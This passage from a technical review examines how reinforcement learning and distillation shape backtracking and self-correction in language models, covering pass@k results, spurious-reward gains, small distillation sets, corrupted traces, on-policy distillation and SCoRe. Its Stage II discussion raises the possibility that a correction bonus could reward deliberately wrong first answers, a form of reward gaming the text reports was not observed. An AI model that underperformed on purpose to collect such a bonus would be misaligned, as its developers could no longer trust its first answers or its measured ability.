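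Two imaginary problems show how both scores can be right. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 1% of attempts, and RL raises the rate to 60% on the first but lowers it to 0% on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%. Average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%, because the base model nearly always solved each problem at least once in 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model never solves the second.

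Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Guessing at random among the thousand possible AIME answers would give the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts with a probability of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to AIME 2024 problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had a valid solution for five of six problems, leaving aside an ambiguous seventh, and the RL model for four of six. On the hardest grade-school problems, the base model had a valid solution for 24 of 25 and the RL model for 23 of 25. Yue and colleagues also picked out the base model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems from 2,048 samples, and these tended to be long and to contain reflection. At least these models, then, could produce reflective solutions to hard problems before RL, though they rarely did.

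### Replies to the pass@k argument

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), whose models Yue and colleagues tested, reports that RL raised pass@k by 10 to 30 points. It presents this as strong evidence that RL does more than rerank existing answers. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings if the gains are at smaller values of $k$, where they also found RL ahead.

A better reply is that an average can hide new solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during RL, but the model also lost the ability to solve some problems that the base model could solve, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Some of the gains may be luck. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row,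 and would then have a 40% chance of solving it in another 256. Luck is a harder explanation to defend for a second experiment, in which RL used only problems with no success in eight initial attempts and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

Longer training is another possible answer, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggest scaling RL further. Their results may not apply to R1-Zero, which had a long training run and a far larger base model than theirs. But coverage shrank with training in their experiments, so more steps alone may not help. Changing the order of the problems might help, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues. A model that first masters easier problems may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and GRPO needs at least one success to learn from.

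RL might also create something new by combining skills that the model already has. This matters for backtracking, which combines judging a result, deciding to give up on it and picking up an earlier step. The experiments conflict:

- *OMEGA* (2025) ran RL on pairs of mathematical skills separately. Models often exceeded 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.
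- Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. In its experiments, models chained calculations in which each result feeds into the next. If SFT had included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without any chains in SFT, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each calculation separately.

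*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills did not reliably produce the combination, so RL may need problems that reward the combination directly. Hard mathematics problems reward backtracking, but only if the model sometimes backtracks successfully. The result in *Select and Improve* is more relevant to a warm-up, because RL built on a few short examples of the combination.

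Studies of models' internal workings are also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and interpret. Many of the features that RL strengthened already existed in the base model, but 13 had no measurable link to reasoning in the first RL checkpoints and a clear link at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that RL changes which outputs a model produces but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. If that holds more widely, RL teaches a model to act on errors it could already register.

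### Improvement from random rewards

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. As summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewards for format alone and even rewards for wrong answers also produced large gains. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

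This is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. If $r$ is independent of the attempt $y$, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so they can't all rise together.

Clipping is one possible explanation for why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.9, a 20% rise would be to 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks increases but does block decreases below 0.72. The net effect of random rewards is therefore to make likely tokens even more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would strengthen a habit of reasoning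 in the style of computer code, which works well for that model.

A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards shift the model towards retrieving memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites work against the clipping explanation, which found that clipping's effect was too small to explain the gains. That work also found gains in some models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the models' strength.

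The prompt also affects the score a model starts from. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, but 0.0% with the prompt format DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. RL that starts from 0.0% could appear to teach mathematics while mostly getting the model used to the format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that studies of random rewards used different prompts, which may explain some of their disagreements.

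The effect of RL also depends on the stage of pretraining. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran RL on successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, using synthetic arithmetic word problems. With correct rewards, early checkpoints barely improved, but later ones did. After mid-training, some runs reached high accuracy even with random rewards.

These results weaken any conclusion that rests on Qwen alone. If a Qwen model improves on MATH-500 after RL, it may have learned little from the reward, and an increase in reflection during training need not have caused the improvement. Training a copy with random rewards would help show whether the reward mattered, as would testing a second model family, which is why Kim and colleagues' choice of Llama was useful. The doubt about Qwen applies less to the Countdown experiments, because researchers generate the puzzles and a model can't have memorised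 the answers. It also applies less to R1-Zero, which scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a contest held after V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024.

### What "emerge" can mean

There is only weak evidence that RL creates backtracking, which is what people may mean when they say that it emerges in RL. V3-Base reflected before R1-Zero's training, and most base models that never wrote "wait" still didn't after RL. Wei and Kim's proof also starts from a model that already has some chance of backtracking. However, no finite sample can prove that a behaviour was absent before RL. RL may well create new combinations of existing skills, and the best sign of this in mathematics is the problems that became solvable after 256 failures.

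They may also mean that RL makes backtracking more frequent, which has much better support. This happened in R1-Zero, in the developers' runs on OLMo-3 and in the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown, though Kou and colleagues' GRPO runs show that RL does not always have this effect. A large enough increase in frequency amounts to a new ability for a user who asks a question once, because that user gains nothing from a solution the model finds once in a thousand attempts.

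A third possibility is that RL leads the model to backtrack at better moments. The evidence is mixed. Kou and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in otherwise correct solutions and recorded whether a word of doubt followed within two sentences. After RL, OLMo-3 was better at expressing doubt after errors rather than after correct steps, but it also expressed doubt more readily in general. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers from R1-Zero to each question in a set on which it sometimes reflected. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. Reflection might still have helped, since a model may reflect most when an attempt is going badly.

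## Copying the reasoning of models already trained by reinforcement learning

Once RL has produced a model that reflects and backtracks, other models can learn from its reasoning traces through SFT. On hard mathematics, this form of SFT has worked best. The traces already contain the model's false starts, so researchers don't have to build a search tree or insert mistakes.

### One Qwen model trained both ways

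DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, with no RL afterwards. To find out whether RL would have done as well without a teacher, the company also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters, by RL alone. That run took more than 10,000 steps on problems from mathematics, code and science. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

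| Training of the 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, vote among 64 answers | MATH-500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 |
| SFT on R1's samples | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 |

On AIME, a single answer from the distilled model was right more often than a majority vote among 64 answers from the RL model. Extra computation at test time can't explain that gap unless the distilled model's answers were more than 64 times as long. On MATH-500, both models scored close to the maximum and differed by only 2.7 points.

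The comparison doesn't account for the teacher's training. The distilled model benefits from RL that DeepSeek ran on a model about twenty times larger. The result therefore shows that a 32B model gained more from copying the reasoning of a large RL-trained model than from its own RL, but not that SFT can replace RL. DeepSeek makes a similar point, saying that distillation is economical but that going beyond the best existing models may still need larger base models and more RL. It also expects that RL after distillation would raise the students' scores substantially, but leaves that experiment to others.

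RL alone has had mixed results on smaller models. In DeepSeek's early trials, a 7B and a 16B model wrote longer answers during RL but fell into repetition, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A later RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The 7B model distilled from R1 scored 55.5%, and even the 1.5B one scored 28.9%.

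### A thousand examples

Two studies from early 2025 suggested that a student model needs far fewer than 800,000 samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, write a trace for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 examples from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

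Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, selected 817 problems from tens of millions, keeping those that even R1 often failed to solve. They collected solutions from people, R1 and other models, and chose well-organised ones that included frequent checks of their own steps. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model.

| Training | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
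|---|---|---|---|
| None, as measured for s1 | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| None, as measured for LIMO | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |

The two studies report AIME scores ten points apart for the same model before training, so LIMO's lead over s1 means little. s1 reached its better-known score of 56.7% with budget forcing, in which a program adds "Wait" when the model tries to stop reasoning and makes it continue. Budget forcing can also cut reasoning short. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such models to the low scores they get when a program cuts their reasoning short.

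Both groups explain their results by arguing that pretraining has already given the model the mathematics and many examples of reasoning, and that a small set of traces activates what it has learned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this view. Ye and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. That model reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500. The correctness of the examples seems to matter little. A grading model graded only 53.6% of the s1 solutions as correct, which fits the finding that traces with wrong answers still made good warm-ups for Countdown.

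The result for the older Qwen model shows that a few hundred examples are not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show what the newer model had already learned. The newer model may have learned more mathematics. Its training data may also have included AIME 2024, since Qwen1.5 came out at almost the same time as the exam and Qwen2.5 seven months after it. Or its pretraining data may have contained texts by reasoning models, in which case the examples reactivated something the model had learned earlier by imitation. Because of this last possibility, DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates o1, for one of its RL runs.

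More examples still help. The model distilled from 800,000 samples beats both small-data models by at least 15 points on AIME, and Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. Their own test of quantity was inconclusive. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the 1,000 they selected, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points.

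The choice of examples had a clearer effect. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%, and training on a set chosen only for variety gave 26.7%. Ye and colleagues had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems and trained a model on each. The model trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on easy problems. Harder problems also produce longer traces, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length.

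### Damaging the traces on purpose

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) corrupted traces in various ways before training on them, to find out which parts a student needs. They had first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 intact R1 traces, which raised its score from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.8% to 90.8% on MATH-500. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changed fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Another model trained on the same public set of traces, Bespoke-32B, scored 63.3% on AIME in Muennighoff and colleagues' table, a difference of two problems.

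For the corruption experiments, Li and colleagues used 4,618 traces with correct answers to mathematics problems, generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. Each trace has a long section of thoughts followed by a tidy solution. The last column below averages the two benchmarks shown and two others, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad problems).

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average |
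|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 84.8 | 56.7 |
| Intact | 40.0 | 89.2 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers instead | 30.0 | 88.6 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 85.6 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| All reflection words removed | 33.3 | 86.6 | 63.0 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 26.7 | 82.0 | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 26.7 | 84.2 | 53.5 |
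| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 79.2 | 49.5 |
| 67% of steps from other problems | 20.0 | 81.8 | 52.0 |
| All steps from other problems | 10.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 |

Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the average score by 3.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Removing 20% of the reflection words gave an average of 62.3, removing 50% gave 65.9, and removing all of them gave 63.0. Since removing more words did less harm than removing 20%, differences of about three points are weak evidence of an effect. The traces with wrong answers may also have come from harder problems, which would have offset some of the harm.

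Reasoning traces still change course after words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" are removed. The student learned nearly as much from the edited traces, so the words themselves contributed little to what the originals taught.

The random digits look like the most surprising result, because they turn calculations into nonsense such as "1+1=3". But a student can recover the right digits from a large number of corrupted examples. If a program replaces 70% of digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the correct digit remains in place with probability

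$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37,$$

and each wrong digit appears with probability 0.07. The correct digit is still by far the most likely one to come next, so a model that learns these frequencies and writes the most probable digit will still calculate correctly. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and nothing is left to learn from. This would explain why the average score barely moves up to 70% and then falls to 2.7.

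### Structure and content

For the structural changes, Li and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to divide the thoughts into steps, with a new step wherever there was backtracking, self-checking or another break in the line of thought. They then shuffled steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems, leaving the final solution unchanged.

Length and vocabulary alone don't produce the gain. Shuffling all the steps removed the whole benefit of the training, although the students still wrote like reasoning models. On AIME, their answers averaged 18,054 tokens and 210 reflection words, compared with 13,088 and 143 after training on intact traces. More than 92% of their answers opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". When two thirds of the steps came from other problems, the students' AIME answers were almost exactly as long as normal and had more reflection words,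 but only half as many were correct.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that each step in a trace has to follow from the text before it. This fits all the results better than their own broader conclusion, that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps has minimal impact. Replacing every digit with a random one changes the content, and it did more damage than any structural change. Shuffling just a third of the steps gave an average of 62.3, about the same as corrupting 70% of the digits. And replacing a geometry step with one from combinatorics changes the content of the trace as much as its structure. A student trained on steps that don't follow from the earlier text learns to write such steps itself. Cai and colleagues' mismatched puzzle traces failed in the same way.

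Training on truncated reasoning also hurts performance outside mathematics. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained models to operate websites using a teacher's recorded sessions. The student completed 41.5% of tasks when trained with the teacher's full reasoning and 33.6% when trained with none. Cutting each passage of reasoning after 500 characters lowered the rate to 31.0%, and cutting after 250 characters lowered it to 26.8%, both worse than including no reasoning.

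The rows with deleted steps are the closest to a test of backtracking. Deleting all the thoughts leaves only the same teacher's direct solutions to the same problems, and training on these made the model worse than no training. Li and colleagues infer that a student needs to see dead ends and recoveries. However, the deletion also removes all the ordinary working, and the students' AIME answers shrank from 13,088 tokens to 620. Kim and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by removing only the reflection and the detours. They found that backtracking added 3.8 points on MATH-500 after SFT, whereas here training on the intact traces gave a score 10 points higher than training on the bare solutions.

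Li and colleagues also measured the gain in terms of computation by having the original Qwen model answer each OlympiadBench question up to 128 times, counting a question as solved if any answer was right. The model fine-tuned on R1 traces, answering once, did about as well as the original with 2 to 16 attempts. On the same benchmark, the model fine-tuned on QwQ traces wrote about seven times as many tokens as the original. Repeated short attempts can therefore roughly keep up with one long trace, as on Countdown, but only with a perfect checker. Muennighoff and colleagues found that majority voting, which needs no checker, never caught up with s1 when applied to the original Qwen model.

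This also fits the view that fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already has, at least for problems that the original model solves within a few attempts. Models that are weaker before fine-tuning gain less from small training sets. Llama-3.1-8B improved only marginally on OlympiadBench after training on the 17,000 traces. By contrast, DeepSeek's 8B Llama student, trained on 800,000 samples, reached 50.4% on AIME 2024 and 89.1% on MATH-500. With enough samples, distillation can apparently teach new abilities as well as elicit existing ones.

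### Traces from a teacher and traces from a search tree

DeepSeek had tried tree search too. It split answers into steps, searched over them with the help of a trained value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, and trained on the solutions it found. It gave up because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and because an accurate value model proved hard to train. ASTRO's rollouts avoid the need for a value model, but the resulting texts still differ from those of a reasoning model in several ways:

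| | Texts from ASTRO's search trees | Traces from R1 or QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Llama 3.3, in separate branches that a program joins together | The teacher, in the attempt it is writing |
| Who detects them | The program, using the answer key | The teacher, without the key |
| How doubt is phrased | One fixed question before either verdict | Many phrases, such as "Hmm", "Let me verify" and "Alternatively" |
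| Where backtracks fall | After a complete wrong solution | At any point, often after a single step |
| Length of the student's answers after SFT | 1,600 to 1,800 tokens on its RL problems | 3,551 tokens on MATH-500 and 13,088 on AIME |

A problem that Li and colleagues print with a short and a long answer shows what the doubts in such traces look like. It asks for how many integers $n$ the square root of

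$$\frac{\log(n^2) - (\log n)^2}{\log n - 3}$$

is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The short answer assumes that the denominator has to be positive and derives $n > 1000$. It then finds that the numerator requires $n \le 100$, notes the contradiction, drops the first condition and answers 100. The long answer tests a number from every interval and correctly finds that $n = 1$ and all $n$ from 100 to 999 work, which makes 901.

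The long answer contains "wait" eight times. Five of these concern whether to count $n = 100$, and none of the eight leads the model to abandon an approach. The answer is correct because it tests all the intervals, including those where the numerator and denominator are both negative. A student model trained on such traces gets a lot of practice at small checks and perhaps little at abandoning an approach, whereas ASTRO's texts have the opposite bias.

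Other constructed traces lie between the two kinds. *Project Aletheia* (2026) instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a backtracking engine while solving logic puzzles. The model recorded the current state, marked each conflict and then wrote the corrective steps. A program confirmed the final answers of 496 out of 500 traces but did not check the intermediate steps. A model writes the text, as in distillation, but the format requires it to state what went wrong.

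Stating the reason for backtracking may matter a good deal. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) fine-tuned several models on records of searches for solutions to puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown values. The training loss fell to about 0.001, yet the models solved only 1% to 7% of new puzzles. According to the paper, the models learned to write the verdict on each guess as just another word. The text before a verdict was always correct during training, but in use the models had to rely on text they had written themselves. The hidden values cannot be derived by working forward from the puzzle, so a model that imitates the search can copy only its form.

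Stream of Search did much better with recorded searches, probably because its traces showed the calculation behind each judgment. ASTRO's traces are closer to the failed case because they express doubts without explaining them. The doubts in a reasoning model's traces may serve no purpose, but they usually refer to something already written in the trace.

Distillation has produced much higher scores. The 70B Llama model distilled from R1 reached 70.0% on AIME 2024 and 94.5% on MATH-500, whereas ASTRO's final model, also a 70B Llama, reached 30.0% and 81.8% after both SFT and RL. This is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of trace, because DeepSeek used over twenty times as many examples, a much stronger teacher and the newer Llama 3.3 as the student. Sprague and colleagues compared SkillFactory traces with QwQ traces more fairly, and neither kind led to higher scores on every benchmark.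 A matched experiment would train copies of one model on equal numbers of tokens from each source, covering the same problems, and would use a single teacher to write both the search tree and the long traces.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the traces of a distilled 7B Qwen model and compared which sentences each model attended to most later in the text. These sentences matched more often after training, which is modest evidence that a student model learns something about which steps to weight heavily, as well as the teacher's phrases. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that the pattern of backtracking in a finished trace carries information about its quality, but using that pattern to choose which traces to keep worked no better than a simple limit of 10,000 or 12,000 tokens.

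### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation is off-policy, with the drawbacks that this brings. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_E$ for the teacher and $v$ for a possible next token. At each position of the student's text, the loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

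$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_E(v)}.$$

Suppose the student has just made a mistake and has only two options, carrying on or writing "Wait". The student assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the teacher, given the same text, assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is $0.9 \log 4.5 + 0.1 \log 0.125$, or about 1.15, and training reduces it by making the student more likely to write "Wait". The student thus learns to recover from its own mistakes, which traces from a search program or the teacher may not include.

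Unlike RL, copying a teacher's probabilities gives every token its own target, even in a failed attempt. But the student then depends on the teacher, whose probabilities measure how likely it is to write each token next, not whether that token is correct. In Wei and Kim's graph, copying a model trained by RL was enough to learn to back out of dead ends, but that teacher never made a mistake.

A developer can save computation by using only the token that the student wrote. In the example, carrying on would then score −1.50 and "Wait" would score +2.08. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that these single-token estimates vary a lot and often make training unstable, so DeepSeek computes the full sum over the vocabulary.

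The method also requires the student's texts to resemble the teacher's somewhat from the start. If they look nothing alike, most of the student's texts carry almost no useful signal and a few dominate the update. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this as the reason on-policy methods, including RL, usually follow a short stage of SFT. That stage brings the student's texts close enough to good ones for the later training to work.

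One way to test how much of the gain comes from copying is to remove the stronger teacher. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) does this with OPSA, an on-policy method that needs no external supervision. At points where several continuations have similar probability, OPSA makes the longer, more reflective ones more likely. After an OPSA warm-up, 40 steps of GRPO raised a 4B model's validation accuracy, averaged over four attempts, by about 9 points. This doesn't show how much the warm-up contributed, because GRPO might also have improved the model without it. But if a model can become more reflective without a teacher, some of what on-policy distillation appears to transfer may already be in the student.

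### How current open models combine the stages

In 2025, the usual training sequence alternated between SFT and RL. *What Broke & Why* describes Qwen3's training as a warm-up on long chains of thought, then RL on problems with checkable answers, a stage that combines different modes of answering, and general RL. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated in a similar way.

DeepSeek-V4 changed the last part of training. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT and then GRPO. It then trains one student model on texts the student itself generates, with more than ten of these specialists as teachers. This on-policy distillation entirely replaces the single RL stage on mixed tasks that previously combined the skills. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or with averaging the parameters of several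 models.

Others have adopted the same arrangement. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists that serve as teachers, and *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the model of that name, lists nine. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the developers also merge several fine-tuned models to form the student. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a much smaller model, whose developers instead use ordinary distillation and alternate RL with short rounds of SFT.

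| Model | Order of training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | SFT on long chains of thought, RL, fusion of modes, general RL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL for each specialist, on-policy distillation into one model |
| Solar Open 2 | SFT, RL, specialists, on-policy distillation |
| Kimi K3 | SFT, RL specialists, on-policy distillation |
| InfiX-V1 | SFT, RL specialists, merging of SFT models, on-policy distillation |
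| Limite 1B | Distillation, training on preferences, RL alternating with short SFT stages |

All of these sequences begin with imitation, so the developers evidently don't rely on RL to produce long reasoning from a pretrained model, even though R1-Zero showed that it can work. RL is still central because it trains the specialists that the final model copies. Limite 1B's developers think SFT introduces particular abilities and RL sharpens them. They started with distillation because their base model had never been trained on long reasoning texts or its own attempts.

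These recipes are much weaker evidence about backtracking than a controlled experiment would be. Developers may keep the warm-up to make output readable or to improve tool use, and they often don't disclose the data they use in it. The Solar report explicitly omits the composition of the data for its first two stages. The data may also matter more than the order of the stages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation with no new algorithms, and attributes essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks.

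## Training models to correct their own mistakes

On-policy distillation teaches a student model to recover from its own mistakes, but it requires a teacher that can already do this. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (September 2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train self-correction using only a model's own answers. They began with SFT on examples of corrections, which achieved little. After working out why, they developed an RL method called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning).

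### Two attempts at each problem

The model solves a problem and is then told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any error it finds. The instruction is the same whether the solution is right or wrong. In one example, $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder for $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$. A model trained with SCoRe first computes 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and correctly answers 3.

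This is a coarse form of backtracking, since the model rewrites the whole solution, but it makes the effect easy to measure. If the first attempt is right with probability $a$, and the model corrects a share $f$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones, the second attempt changes accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - ab.$$

Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model in the mathematics experiments, was bad at correcting its own mistakes. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it corrected 23 wrong answers but changed 79 correct answers to wrong ones.

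Kumar and colleagues built two kinds of SFT data from the model's own outputs. For STaR, they kept cases where a wrong first attempt was followed by a correct second one. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a separately generated correct solution to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both solutions were correct. The table gives percentages of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Corrected | Spoiled |
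|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every STaR training example changed a wrong answer into a right one, and the model learned to change answers, including right ones. In the best supervised fine-tuning (SFT) result, from Pair-SFT, the model corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

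### Why the corrections did not carry over

One cause is that the training data contains different errors from those the model now makes. Kumar and colleagues regularly tested the model during Pair-SFT. It got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from the original model, even on problems outside the training data, but worse at correcting its own current first attempts. Similarly, in programming, Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that the model could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

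The other cause is what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. The model learns to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing. After SFT, many second attempts were identical to the first.

RL on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch in errors but not the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, the model gets the same reward whether it learns to improve its answer between attempts or to get the answer right the first time and repeat it. Repeating an answer doesn't help on a new problem where the first attempt is wrong, but the training reward doesn't penalize it.

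### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe has two RL stages. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two attempts, $r$ for a reward of 1 or 0, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model. Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The penalty applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to what the original model would write. The model can therefore increase its reward only by improving the second attempt.

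Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha\,(r(y_2) - r(y_1))$. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model learned to give wrong first answers in order to correct them, although the bonus could in principle encourage this.

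The accuracy gain from the first attempt to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without Stage I and to 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing RL with STaR in Stage II also reduced the gain to 2.2 and made both attempts less accurate.

SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second was 15.6 points better with SCoRe than without training. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Because the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct, the share it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

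The untrained model's second attempt is also a weak baseline, because that model does better when it isn't asked to revise. RL on single attempts reached 61.8% with one solution, while SCoRe reached 64.4% with two, a difference of 13 problems. Kumar and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using majority votes with 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 solutions with one revision each raised it by 10.5.

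### After SCoRe

Four months later, R1-Zero surpassed these scores, reaching 95.9% on MATH-500. It reflected within a single chain of thought and was trained without a bonus for improvement. Prompting a model to revise has had mixed results since. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) find consistent gains on tasks where the model has something specific to do on its second look, such as checking explicit constraints.

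The most direct successor is PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), in which the model first checks its answer and rewrites it only if the check finds an error. During RL, it earns a reward for each correct answer and each correct verdict. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, also wrote their own version of SCoRe, since no official code was available, and compared the methods on MATH-500:

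| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B, first | Llama 3 8B, first | Qwen2.5 1.5B, final | Llama 3 8B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 26.6 |
| RL on single attempts | 61.6 | 32.4 | 62.4 | 32.4 |
| Plain RL on two attempts | 62.1 | 33.3 | 64.0 | 35.4 |
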